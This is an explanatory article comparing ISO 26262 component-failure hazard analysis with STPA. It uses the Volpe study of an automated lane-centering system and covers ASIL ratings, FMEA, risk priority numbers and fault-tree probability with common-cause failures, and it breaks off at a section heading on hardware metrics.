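# STPA and component-failure hazard analysis in automotive functional safety

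## Failures, hazards and control in a car's electronics

In the car industry, functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. These systems include steering, braking, airbags and driver assistance, along with their software. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published the industry's common standard for functional safety, ISO 26262, in 2011. The standard is voluntary, but a company that adopts it must work out how each system could hurt someone, and design against it, before a vehicle goes on sale.

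Engineers look for those dangers in two ways. In the older one, component-failure analysis, they either suppose that a part or a piece of software fails and trace the effects upwards, or start from an unwanted event and work down to the failures that would produce it. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed the newer one, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from the commands that drivers and electronic controllers give. The analyst asks when a command would be dangerous, whether or not anything has broken.

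### A car that keeps itself in lane

The Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, applied both approaches to automated lane centering for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) describes a design that is not specific to any manufacturer.

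Lane centering steers continuously. Lane keep assist, a simpler system, intervenes only as the car nears an edge of the lane, while lane departure warning just alerts the driver.

Lane detection sensors first locate the lane markings and the edges of the road. Production cars use cameras for the markings, sometimes supported by radar or sonar, and maps or satellite positioning may supply advance information about roadworks or a slip road. Other sensors measure the car's speed, its sideways acceleration and its yaw rate (how fast it is rotating about a vertical axis). From these inputs the control module, a small computer, calculates a reference trajectory, the path that the car should follow within the lane. On a bend, this path may run closer to the inside line than down the middle of the lane, as a human driver's does. The module compares the reference trajectory with the car's actual position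 and heading, calculates the correction, and converts it into a command for another system to carry out.

That other system is nearly always the power steering. It receives a request for a certain torque, reconciles it with the driver's steering and with requests from elsewhere in the car, and turns the front wheels. Some designs cap the requested torque, for example at 3 newton-metres in either direction, so that the driver can overpower it, but the cap may also limit how sharp a bend the system can handle. Braking harder on one side can also turn the car, but continuous braking would slow it and make the brakes fade, so Becker and colleagues treat braking as a supplement or a back-up.

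The driver turns lane centering on and off with a switch. Turning the wheel sharply, signaling or braking can also suspend it, depending on the manufacturer. Sensors monitor the driver's awareness, for example a torque sensor that detects hands on the wheel or a camera that faces the driver. At Levels 1 and 2 of driving automation (on a scale from 0 to 5), where the driver must still watch the road, Becker and colleagues assume that the system switches itself off once the sensors detect an inattentive driver. According to one owner's manual, this may happen within five seconds.

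The Volpe team analyzed the lane sensors, the control module, the driver, the driver's switches and displays, and the connections between them. It left the steering and brakes to separate reports and assumed that they worked properly. It also excluded cases in which the sensors misread the road because of poor light or some other cause that isn't an electronic malfunction. This last exclusion follows from the way ISO 26262 defines its terms, though it looks odd in a safety study of a system that depends on cameras.

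### Faults and failures

ISO 26262 calls the subject of the analysis the *item*. An item is a system, or a combination of systems, that performs a vehicle function. Here the item is the lane-centering system.

A *fault* is an abnormal condition that can cause an item, or some element of it, to fail. Suppose that a memory cell in the control module goes bad, and that this cell holds the camera's calibration. The module now calculates a position 40 centimetres to the left of the true one, which is an *error*, a discrepancy between a computed value and the correct one. If the car then wanders off its path, lane centering has suffered a *failure*: an intended behaviour has ended because a fault has shown itself. (Whether a flawed requirement can also count as a failure is a harder matter, and the wording has changed between editions.)

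Whether a problem is called a fault or a failure depends on the level of the system being described. Under the guidelines in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the failure of a component is a fault of the item. If a lane camera stops working, the camera has failed, but lane centering has only a fault. Lane centering may still avoid failing if the control module detects the problem and a second sensor can take over.

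*Malfunctioning behaviour* is the broadest of the terms. It covers any failure of the item and any unintended behaviour that departs from its design intent. The malfunctions that Becker and colleagues list include a control module calculating the right torque in the wrong direction and one requesting torque when the car is already on its path, although neither module has stopped working in the everyday sense.

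ISO 26262 also separates failures by origin. A *random hardware failure* can occur at any time in the hardware's life and follows a probability distribution, according to *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary from Ansys, which sells safety-analysis software. For instance, engineers cannot predict when a transistor in a particular lane camera will burn out, but they can predict the rate of such failures with reasonable accuracy. A *systematic failure* arises deterministically from something people did during development, manufacturing or maintenance. If a programmer swaps a plus for a minus and the module steers left instead of right on a certain kind of bend, every car with that software will do the same on every such bend. All software faults and some hardware faults are systematic in this scheme.

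The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A second camera protects against the first one burning out, but a second copy of the faulty program does not help because, as the chipmaker Microchip's glossary *Abbreviations and Definitions* explains, both copies would misbehave identically. Duplicated hardware can have the same weakness. ISO gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and treats a gap of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both sensors go wrong together and stay within 5 °C of each other, the system does not detect the fault.

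### Two meanings of "hazard"

ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item, and harm as physical injury or damage to people's health. A dangerous situation in which nothing malfunctions is therefore not a hazard under this definition.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard differently, as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in the worst environmental conditions. A loss is anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death, injury, property damage, pollution or a ruined reputation. (The Volpe team considered only one loss, a crash.) The definition deliberately leaves the cause open. For example, it is a hazard if the vehicle doesn't keep a safe distance from obstacles, and "brake failure" and "operator is distracted" are possible causes of that hazard. Leveson and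 Thomas argue that analysts who write the brakes into the hazard itself will tend to overlook less obvious ways of reaching the same state.

A car might drift out of its lane on a motorway because of a bad memory cell, because snow covers the lane markings even though the camera performs to its specification, or because the driver believes that lane centering is on when it is off. An STPA analyst would treat these as three possible causes of one hazard, whereas under ISO 26262 only the memory cell gives rise to a hazard.

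The other two fall under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2022), which covers hazards from insufficient specification or performance and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It complements ISO 26262, which is based on the assumption that the intended function is itself safe.

The two definitions also treat circumstances differently. Under ISO 26262, engineers pair each hazard with a driving situation, such as a car that starts to buck as it pulls out across an intersection. The hazard's rating (its Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL) depends partly on how often drivers are in that situation and whether they could still avoid harm. STPA's definition assumes the worst case. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant, whose designers can't control the wind or the location of the nearest city but can control whether the plant releases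 radioactive material. The release is therefore the hazard, even if the wind would carry the material out to sea on most days.

The practical importance of the difference is less clear than the definitions suggest. For lane centering, Becker and colleagues identified five hazards by the conventional route and six by STPA, then merged the sixth into one of the five. However, they had agreed beforehand to concentrate on electronic malfunctions, which probably made the two lists more alike. Van Eikema Hommes (2016) compared six standards for NHTSA in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* and raised the more worrying possibility that a definition tied to design intent may not address unsafe interactions between systems that all work as intended. ISO 26262 covers interactions between systems, but only where malfunctioning behaviour is involved.

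### The whole item first, its parts later

The first step in ISO 26262, the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), concerns the behaviour of the whole item. Engineers ask what happens if lane centering steers too much, steers too little or disengages without warning, and they can answer without knowing which chip failed. The Volpe team could therefore do this step without a specific design. Some of the later work does involve going through a parts list and asking what happens when each part breaks.

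In ISO's airbag example, engineers consider components only after they have defined what the system must do. The hazard is that the airbag deploys when it shouldn't. The engineers turn this into a *safety goal*, a top-level requirement that the airbag deploy only in a crash that calls for it. Next they might decide on a redundant function to detect a collision. They then specify the components, in this case two independent accelerometers that point in different directions and two independent firing circuits, both of which must close before the airbag deploys.

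Van Eikema Hommes describes the same division in the standard's terms. Hazard analysis takes place at the item level, and "safety analysis", with methods such as failure mode and effects analysis and fault tree analysis, follows at lower levels. The division isn't strict, since the first edition also lists failure mode and effects analysis as an item-level method. Becker and colleagues add that ISO 26262 doesn't endorse any particular method for either stage, which is why they could use STPA in both.

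The two traditions disagree about whether hazard analysis should start from the specified functions, not about whether it should examine whole systems or parts. In a HARA, analysts take functions that have already been specified and look for departures from them. Leveson and Thomas warn newcomers to STPA against this, because a specified function may itself be unsafe and users may not behave as the designers expect.

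### Where the methods came from

The component-failure methods are older than automotive electronics. According to an editor's note in the study by Becker and colleagues, the US Department of Defense coined the term *failure mode effects analysis* in a 1949 military standard, MIL-P-1629. In this method, now usually called "failure mode *and* effects analysis" (FMEA), engineers list how each part or function can fail, why, and with what effect. Fault tree analysis works back from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that would cause it. Van Eikema Hommes, writing in 2016, dates both methods to some 50 to 60 years earlier, which is slightly too recent for FMEA if the 1949 date is right. When the methods appeared, most engineered systems were mechanical, and the main safety problem was random hardware failures, which both methods still handle well.

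ISO 26262 has a separate origin in IEC 61508, a generic standard for electronic safety systems that the International Electrotechnical Commission intended as a base for standards in individual industries. The model for IEC 61508 was something like an industrial plant, with a control system and perhaps a separate protection system, such as a safety valve, to handle hazards the control system does not prevent. A car often has no separate protection system, and its safety, as ISO puts it, "depends on the behaviour of the control systems themselves". Engineers can validate a single plant on site after installing it, but a carmaker has to finish validation before mass production begins and must coordinate a chain of suppliers along the way.

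The first edition of ISO 26262 covered passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. The second, published in December 2018, added trucks, buses and motorcycles. A third is in preparation. Comments on a working draft of the vocabulary for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* closed on 3 March 2026, and the draft's scope is still hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), from the safety-testing company UL, gave 2027 as the earliest likely publication date.

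STPA grew out of dissatisfaction with older methods. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) recalls that an engineer at Hughes Aircraft introduced her to "software safety" when he called about a torpedo project. About twenty years later, around 2000, she had become discouraged because engineers were diligently performing safety analyses that seemed to have little effect on accidents. Fault trees and FMEA had barely changed, although the systems they were used to analyze had become digital. She concluded that the problem lay in the underlying assumptions about how accidents happen.

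Traditionally, an accident is assumed to result from a chain of events. For example, moisture gets into a steel tank and corrodes it, the weakened metal bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure someone. Breaking any link in the chain prevents the injury. Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), treats an accident as a case of inadequate control, in which a human or machine controller did not keep the system within safe limits. Possible reasons include a broken part, missing feedback, or two controllers that work against each other. STAMP is a model of causes, and STPA is the method that applies it to a system before an accident happens. Analysts first decide which losses and hazards to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls what.

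Leveson and Thomas give a car example of the kind of event that prompted STPA, in which the devices involved all worked as designed. A rental company in Washington State had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Customers drove the cars onto local ferries and switched off the engines. The movement of the ferries triggered the devices, and the cars would not start on arrival. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks, but the only losses were time and towing.

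## How ISO 26262 gets from vehicle functions to safety goals

Development under ISO 26262 begins with the *concept phase*. Engineers define the item, work out what hazards its malfunctions could cause, rate the risk of each hazard, and write a safety goal to prevent it.

Becker and colleagues published their lane-centering study in August 2018, four months before the second edition of the standard, so they followed the first. The two editions differ little at this stage. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011) listed "initiation of the safety lifecycle" between defining the item and analyzing its hazards. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) no longer lists that step in the concept phase, so the hazard analysis moved from Clause 7 to Clause 6. The 2018 edition also adds a subsection for trucks and buses. ISO's summary of the main changes lists no changes to the risk classes or the table that combines them.

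### Defining the item

An item definition sets out what the system contains, how it works and what the engineers assume. These decisions limit which problems the analysis can find. The Volpe team's item includes the requests that lane centering receives from other systems, such as a request to suspend steering during an automatic lane change. But the team excluded faults inside those other systems, so the study doesn't cover a mistaken request that arrives intact. The team also excluded poor maintenance, such as fitting the wrong replacement part.

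The team assumed that lane centering only keeps the car in its lane, and that any system for steering round obstacles would need its own analysis. It also gave the design no credit for a second camera or any other safety measure, because the risk rating is supposed to determine how dependable those measures must be. It can't do that if the analysts have already counted on them.

Becker and colleagues wrote beside each assumption what would follow if it were false. For example, they assumed the same basic architecture at every level of automation, and warned that their results might not apply to a highly automated car with a different architecture.

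### From functions to malfunctions

The team next listed 24 functions. Five concern the driver's controls and alerts, nine concern sensing the road, eight cover the control module's calculations and communications, and two cover diagnostics and fault detection.

To find malfunctions, the analysts used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which they apply a set of guidewords to each function and ask how it could depart from its design intent. The international guide to the method, IEC 61882, suggests 11 guidewords and lets analysts adapt them. The Volpe team used seven. Applied to the function "calculate the torque needed to return to the reference path", they gave these results:

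| Guideword | Malfunction | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of function | Calculates no torque | Insufficient lateral adjustment |
| More than intended | Calculates too much torque | Excessive lateral adjustment |
| Less than intended | Calculates too little torque | Insufficient lateral adjustment |
| Intermittent | Calculates the torque only some of the time | Either |
| Incorrect direction | Calculates torque the wrong way, for example clockwise instead of counterclockwise | Excessive lateral adjustment |
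| Not requested | Calculates a torque when the car is already on its path | Excessive lateral adjustment |
| Locked function | Calculates the same torque wherever the car is | Either |

"Lateral adjustment" means moving the car sideways within its lane. The locked function can lead to either hazard, depending on the value at which the torque sticks. A torque stuck near zero would let the car run wide on a bend, while one stuck at a high value would pull it out of its lane on a straight road.

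The team applied seven guidewords to 24 functions, which makes 168 pairs, and recorded 153 malfunctions. The counts differ because some pairs make no sense and others can be read in more than one way. "Activate the system at the driver's input" produced only four malfunctions, while "Detect the roadway environment" produced ten. Two of those ten involve a wrong direction, one from a mirrored camera image and the other from swapped left and right camera channels.

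The analysts then asked what each malfunction would do to the whole vehicle. They judged that 113 of the 153 could lead to one or more of five hazards:

- The system steers too little, and the car drifts out of its lane (insufficient lateral adjustment).
- The system steers the car out of its lane, perhaps by overcorrecting (excessive lateral adjustment).
- Lane centering disengages without warning.
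- The driver and the system hand over control badly, for example because the driver has too little time to react or doesn't know who is steering.
- Lane centering interferes with another vehicle system.

The other 40 malfunctions, including all six for "store data", seemed harmless. The team then needed to rate only the five hazards, regardless of how many malfunctions could lead to each.

The totals have little significance. Becker and colleagues treated the detection of left and right lane markings as two functions and found the same seven malfunctions for each. Merging them would cut the total to 146 without losing anything. They say the list isn't exhaustive and depends on the item definition, the reading of the guidewords and the analyst's judgement.

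### Rating a hazard in a situation

In ISO 26262, a *hazardous event* is a hazard paired with a driving situation. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of a car's lights going out on a winding country road at night, a fault that would matter much less at noon.

The Volpe team described its situations with four variables: speed (four bands), road type (six), whether the driver is carrying out a manoeuvre such as a lane change, and whether pedestrians are present. These allow 96 combinations. The team used 48, leaving out impossible cases such as driving over 130 km/h on a local road.

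For each hazardous event, the analysts choose a class for severity, exposure and controllability:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
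| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | (none) | High probability | (none) |

*Severity* is the extent of harm to people if the crash happens. ISO 26262 offers one way to rate it using the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs up to 6. A crash belongs in severity class S3 if the chance of a level 5 or 6 injury is more than 10 percent.

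*Exposure* is how likely the car is to be in the situation, regardless of how often the item malfunctions. Driving at high speed on a divided highway is E4 because it takes up more than 10 percent of operating time, and it would still be E4 if the control module never failed. The ASIL, which sets how strictly engineers must guard against the failure, therefore includes no estimate of the failure rate.

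*Controllability* is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time. This usually means the driver, but the definition also covers passengers and people near the car.

The standard combines the three classes in a table with 36 cells, and adding the three class numbers reproduces every cell. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, and 7 gives A. Anything lower gives QM ("quality management"), which means that the company's ordinary quality processes are enough. According to a note in the vocabulary of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), QM is not itself an ASIL. Only one cell gives D, and half give QM. The table has no cells for class 0, and Becker and colleagues recorded QM for events they judged to be C0.

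Each step down in any class lowers the result by one level, so a hazard that could kill someone doesn't automatically get a high ASIL. For example, an event rated S3, E2 and C1 adds up to 6, which gives QM. This rating means that the situation is rare and that people can usually recover from it, but Becker and colleagues stress that the injury is no less severe.

### One hazard, two drivers

Suppose a car with Level 2 automation, which controls both steering and speed, is travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway with no pedestrians about, and lane centering steers too little. The likely crash is with a rigid object beside the road, which could be fatal, so the severity is S3. Drivers spend more than 10 percent of their time in this situation, so the exposure is E4. If the driver isn't paying attention, nobody is likely to correct the drift, so the controllability is C3. The three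 ratings add up to 10, which makes the event ASIL D.

An attentive driver can steer back into the lane, although the road, the speed and the possible crash are the same. Becker and colleagues rate this as C1 in their detailed ratings, which lowers the total to 8 and makes the event ASIL B.

Level 2 by definition requires the driver to stay engaged, and owner's manuals warn drivers to do so, but Becker and colleagues found several reports of drivers misusing these systems. They also cite a study of lane departure warnings in which disengaged drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a sound or vibration, and other studies in which drivers needed about 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. At 120 km/h a car travels about 23 metres in 0.7 seconds and 333 metres in 10 seconds. The team therefore rated Level 2 twice, once for designs that ensure the driver stays engaged and once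 for designs that don't.

Insufficient steering is one of four hazards whose rating depends on this choice. Excessive steering is ASIL D either way, because the team judged that even an attentive driver could hardly recover if the car suddenly steered itself out of its lane at medium or high speed. The team did not assume any cap on the system's torque. A manufacturer could argue that a driver can overpower a capped system, but the cap would then be a safety measure, and the engineers would have to show that it works.

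The lower rating for an engaged driver depends on the car keeping the driver engaged, which is partly the job of the driver awareness sensors. The team's list of malfunctions includes a failure to monitor the driver's attention. The team assigned this malfunction to the hazard of a bad handover, which is ASIL B for an engaged driver, even though it could leave the driver disengaged.

### From ratings to safety goals

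ISO 26262 requires engineers to give each hazard the strictest ASIL that it receives in any situation. They then write a safety goal for the hazard, and the goal inherits the ASIL. If one goal covers several hazards, it takes the strictest of their ratings. The Volpe team wrote one goal for each hazard:

| Safety goal | Level 1, or Level 2 with an engaged driver | Level 2 with a disengaged driver, or Levels 3 to 5 |
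|---|---|---|
| Prevent insufficient lateral adjustment that takes the car out of its lane or off the road | B | D |
| Prevent excessive lateral adjustment that takes the car out of its lane or off the road | D | D |
| Prevent unexpected loss of lane centering | B | D |
| Ensure a proper transition of control between driver and system | B | D (at Levels 4 and 5, only if a person can take over) |
| Ensure that lane centering coordinates its steering with other systems | B | D |

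The ASIL carries down to the more detailed requirements that engineers later derive from each goal.

An ASIL applies to a hazard of a particular item, so the same movement of the car can have different ratings in different studies. Becker and colleagues give the example of a car that turns when it shouldn't. If the brakes cause the turn, analysts assume the steering works and the driver can use it to correct the car's path. If the steering causes the turn, the driver may have only the brakes to correct it, so the rating may be higher.

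### How wording and detail change the answer

Small differences in wording can change whether a malfunction is rated hazardous. For the function of switching lane centering off at the driver's request, the team rated "does not deactivate" as hazardous and "stuck in activated mode" as not hazardous, though a driver probably couldn't tell them apart. For the function of switching it on, the team instead rated "stuck in deactivated mode" as hazardous and "does not activate" as not hazardous.

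These inconsistencies probably had little effect here, since other malfunctions led to the same five hazards. The team also used the HAZOP only to find hazards, and derived its detailed requirements from later analyses. In a project that used the list of malfunctions directly, an engineer might drop a dangerous malfunction because of its wording.

The level of detail in the situations matters more because it affects exposure. In one example, lane centering steers too little while an attentive driver is travelling at medium speed on an undivided main road. Without pedestrians, the likely crash is head-on, and the team rated it S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B. With pedestrians present, the car may hit one. The team rated this S3 and C1 too, but considered pedestrians uncommon on such roads (E2), so the rating is QM, two levels lower, even though the situation includes more people the car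 could kill.

In this study the worst-case rule keeps the split from lowering the rating, because the situation without pedestrians is still on the list and still gives B. But if the team also kept dividing every situation by weather, time of day and traffic, eventually no single situation would take up 10 percent of driving time. A hazard now rated D would then be rated C or B, although the car and the roads were the same. A split is useful if it changes the likely injury or the driver's chance of recovering, but otherwise it mainly lowers each situation's exposure.

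Too little detail can also lower a rating. Becker and colleagues note that when the system steers too little, how quickly the car leaves its lane depends heavily on the shape of the road, but their four variables don't include curves. An attentive driver is therefore rated C1 on both straight roads and sharp curves. If sharp curves were rated E3 and even an attentive driver could rarely recover there (C3), the total would be 9, giving ASIL C instead of the study's B.

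Long tables of judgements are also prone to simple mistakes. For a Level 1 car at low speed on an undivided main road, the severity of hitting a pedestrian is S3 in the table for insufficient steering but S1 in the table for excessive steering. This inconsistency does not show in the final ratings either, because the worst-case rule takes both hazards' ratings from faster roads.

### What the procedure can miss

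Guidewords work only on functions that somebody has listed. The list of 24 functions includes finding the car's position and calculating the torque, but not working out the reference path, which the control module also does. If the module chose a path that ran over the lane marking, it could locate the car and calculate the torque correctly and still steer the car out of its lane. The team's list includes this hazard, because other malfunctions also lead to it, but doesn't include a badly chosen path as a cause.

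Similarly, the design includes a display that tells the driver whether lane centering is on, but the function list doesn't include showing this status. The closest listed function is alerting the driver when the system disengages or has a fault, so the analysts never used the guidewords to examine a status display that shows "on" when the system is off.

Leveson and Thomas warn that a specified function may itself be unsafe, and one of the functions listed here is an example. It deactivates lane centering if the driver's engagement is inadequate. The team included "Deactivates while driver is NOT engaged in driving task" among the function's malfunctions and rated it hazardous, although this is what the function is specified to do. To their credit, the analysts evidently noticed that switching off the steering while nobody is watching the road is dangerous, but a team that followed the guidewords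 more literally might have missed it.

### Controllability without a driver

Controllability was designed for a person who can react. At Level 3, the driver may look away from the road but must be ready to take over when alerted. Becker and colleagues rated excessive steering at this level C3 because the alert might not give the driver enough time. At Levels 4 and 5, the car may have no steering wheel or pedals. The team found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 for such vehicles and chose C3 throughout, as the most cautious option.

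This choice is defensible, but fixing controllability at C3 removes one of the three factors from the rating. Any hazard that could be fatal in a common driving situation is then ASIL D. All five lane-centering hazards fit that description, so engineers can no longer use the ratings to decide which of them deserves the most attention.

An analysis could instead give credit for another automatic system that could take over, for instance by stopping the car safely. Becker and colleagues declined to do this because no rule requires such a system. Even if a manufacturer fitted one, it is unclear whether its reaction could count. The definition of controllability refers to "timely reactions of the persons involved", possibly with support from external measures, and in this case there is no person for the computer to support.

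## How component failures are traced and counted

Once engineers have a safety goal, they need to find the failures that could violate it. The usual methods are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis. For hardware, engineers also estimate how often those failures will happen and compare the result with limits that depend on the goal's ASIL.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

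For their lane-centering FMEA, Becker and colleagues used guidance from SAE International, an engineering society. It has seven steps:

1. List each function of the item.
2. Identify the ways in which each function could fail (its *failure modes*).
3. Describe the effects of each failure mode and rank their severity.
4. Identify the possible causes.
5. Rank how likely each cause is to occur.
6. List the features of the design that would prevent or detect the problem.
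7. Rank how likely those features are to detect it.

The team did only the first four steps, because the others need data about a specific design. Its worksheets also leave out severity ranks, and they group the failure modes under the five hazards. This is a *functional* FMEA. A supplier with a finished circuit would do a *design* FMEA, in which a single row might cover one resistor.

The worksheets appear in NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System Appendices* (2018). This is the fullest entry for the control module, with its 20 causes grouped by type:

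| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part | Lane-centering control module |
| Failure mode | Failure of the torque or yaw calculation |
| Effect | Insufficient lateral adjustment, so that the car leaves its lane or the road |
| Causes in the electronics and wiring (7) | Hardware fault; internal connection fault; break in an input or output connection; short from such a connection to ground or voltage; short to another connection; signal connector failure; power connector failure |
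| Causes in the software (3) | Fault in the logic that arbitrates between requests; firmware crash or corrupted parameters; fault in the torque algorithm |
| Causes in the power supply (2) | Supply out of range; poor supply quality |
| Causes in the surroundings (4) | Electromagnetic interference; contamination or corrosion; noise and vibration; temperature |
| Causes in the module's history (4) | Ageing; manufacturing defect; manufacturing variability; servicing |

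The causes are broad because there was no circuit to examine. "Hardware fault" alone covers every chip and circuit board in the module.

The same failure mode, with the same 20 causes, appears again under excessive steering, since a corrupted calculation could be wrong in either direction. The effect of a sensor error depends on its direction. If the yaw rate sensor reads too high, the control module calculates that the car is turning faster than it is and requests too little steering, so the worksheets list this error under insufficient steering. They list a low reading under excessive steering because it makes the module request too much.

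The FMEA lists 53 failure modes and 211 potential faults across 13 systems and components. The control module has the most of both, with 16 failure modes and 37 faults. The steering system has three failure modes but only one fault, failed communication with lane centering, because the team left all other steering faults to a separate report. Eight sensors, switches and displays have between 20 and 23 faults each, mostly from the same generic list. The totals therefore depend more on the study's scope and the length of that list than on how dangerous each component's failures are.

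Going part by part, the FMEA filled one gap in the HAZOP, which had no function for showing the driver whether lane centering is on. The FMEA covers the instrument panel, so it includes a display that reports the wrong status. But the control module's failure modes still don't include a badly chosen reference path.

### The risk priority number

In a full FMEA, engineers rank severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10. A detection rank of 10 means the design controls will almost certainly miss the problem. Multiplying the three ranks gives the *risk priority number*, which ranges from 1 to 1,000. Traditionally, engineers deal with the highest numbers first.

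Ranking faults by risk priority number can put a less dangerous fault above a more dangerous one. Suppose that a fault in the torque algorithm could steer the car into oncoming traffic (severity 10), that it is rare (occurrence 2), and that testing would probably reveal it (detection 4). Its risk priority number is the product of these ratings, 80. A fault that makes the status display flicker might score 4, 6 and 5 on the same scales, which gives 120, so a team working down the list would fix the display first.

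The underlying problem is that the ranks show only an order. An injury of severity 10 isn't twice as bad as one of severity 5, so there is no good reason to multiply the ranks. If each step in occurrence meant a tenfold increase in frequency, moving from 2 to 4 would make a failure a hundred times as common but only double its risk priority number. Adding ranks of this kind would make more sense than multiplying them, and the ASIL table in effect adds its three classes.

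Multiplying the ratings can also give very different faults the same score. A trivial nuisance that happens constantly (severity 2, occurrence 10, detection 4) scores 80, the same as the dangerous torque fault. The Automotive Industry Action Group in the US and VDA, the German car industry association, replaced the risk priority number in their joint 2019 FMEA handbook with a table that gives the most weight to severity.

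### Fault trees

An FMEA considers failures one at a time, so it is poor at finding dangerous combinations. For example, the control module's worksheet includes the failure mode "diagnostic fault". If the diagnostics fail but the torque calculation is correct, the car still steers properly. The danger arises only if the calculation also fails and nothing detects it. Becker and colleagues listed no causes for this failure mode and left it to fault tree analysis.

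A fault tree starts from an unwanted *top event*, such as the violation of a safety goal. The analyst asks what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, and stops at *basic events* such as the failure of a single part. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all be present.

Nabarun Das and Bill Taylor give a small example in *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance Magazine, 2016). A circuit has two warning lamps, and the top event is that neither lights when it should. This happens if a resistor fails open, a capacitor fails short, or both lamps burn out. An OR gate at the top of the tree joins these three branches, and the third branch is an AND gate that joins the two lamp failures.

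A *cut set* is any combination of basic events that produces the top event. It is *minimal* if removing any one event from it would prevent the top event. The circuit has three minimal cut sets: the resistor alone, the capacitor alone, and the two lamps together. This list is useful even without numbers because it shows which parts can violate the safety goal by failing alone.

If the basic events are independent, the probability of an AND gate is the product of its input probabilities. The exact probability of an OR gate with input probabilities *p* and *q* is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), but for rare events engineers add the inputs. If the resistor and the capacitor each have a 0.00002 chance of failing during the car's life and each lamp has a 0.001 chance, then the probability that both lamps fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001, and the probability of the top event is about 0.000041. The pair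 of lamps accounts for only about 2 percent of that total, even though each lamp is 50 times as likely to fail as the resistor.

### When failures are not independent

Duplicating a part looks extremely effective in this arithmetic. If two channels fail independently, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the probability that both fail is 1 in 100 million.

If 1 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both channels, the probability of a shared failure is 0.01 × 0.0001, or 0.000001. The probability of two separate failures is still about 0.00000001, so the total is just over 0.000001. That is about a hundred times the first estimate, even though each channel is as reliable as before.

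This way of splitting failures is called the *beta-factor* model, and *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) divides failure rates the same way. The right value of beta is often uncertain. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses 10 percent as a conservative figure for redundant subsystems. With that value, the joint probability in the example would be about 0.00001, a thousand times the estimate that assumes independent failures.

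Adding a third channel would hardly help. The probability of all three failing independently would be one in a trillion, but with a beta of 1 percent, a shared cause that disables all three would keep the total at about one in a million. Engineers would do better to find and remove the shared cause.

In *dependent failure analysis*, engineers look for *common-cause failures*, in which one cause disables several elements, and *cascading failures*, in which the failure of one element makes another fail. If two lane cameras share a power supply, both could go dark when it fails. This is a common-cause failure, and separate power supplies would prevent it. They would not prevent a cascading failure in which one camera breaks and floods the car's data network with meaningless messages, so that the other camera's images may not get through.

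A fault tree shows such links only if the analyst draws them. Das and Taylor cite evidence that analysts tend to treat even correlated events as independent because they appear in separate boxes. A tree with many AND gates may therefore give a very small probability mainly because nobody checked what the branches have in common.

### Failures that get past a safety mechanism

Das and Taylor's larger example is an electric power steering system, in which a driver chip controls the transistors that feed current to the steering motor. If the chip fails in a way that sends too much current, the car may steer without a command. The estimated rate of this failure is 28 *FIT* (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation.

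The steering has a *safety mechanism*, a technical way to detect or control faults. Sensors measure the motor current, software checks whether the reading is plausible, and a relay cuts the power if it isn't. The check has an estimated *diagnostic coverage* of 90 percent, so it would catch nine in ten of these chip failures. The other 10 percent, or 2.8 FIT, are *residual faults*. Without a safety mechanism, all 28 FIT would be *single-point faults*.

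The remaining 25.2 FIT can cause harm only if the safety mechanism has also failed, for instance because the relay is stuck closed. The car tests the relay at every start, and Das and Taylor assume it starts once an hour on average. If the test can detect the relay fault, the car is unprotected only until the next start. A fault that the test can't detect and the driver doesn't notice is called a *latent fault*, and it may last for the rest of the car's life.

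In this example, 99.98 percent of the calculated probability comes from residual faults and only 0.02 percent from double failures. Raising the diagnostic coverage would therefore reduce the probability far more than fitting a better relay. But the calculation assumes that the failures are independent. The microcontroller that commands the motor also runs the plausibility check, so a single fault in it could both produce a wrong command and disable the check.

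The order of events can matter too. If the relay sticks first and the driver chip then fails, nothing cuts the power. If the chip fails first, the relay opens and the steering motor stops, so a later relay fault may do no harm. An ordinary AND gate gives the same result for both orders. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) uses trees that can represent order. It also criticises the habit of considering no more than two failures together. ISO 26262 requires analysts to consider larger combinations when the safety concept relies on redundant safety mechanisms.

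### The three hardware metrics

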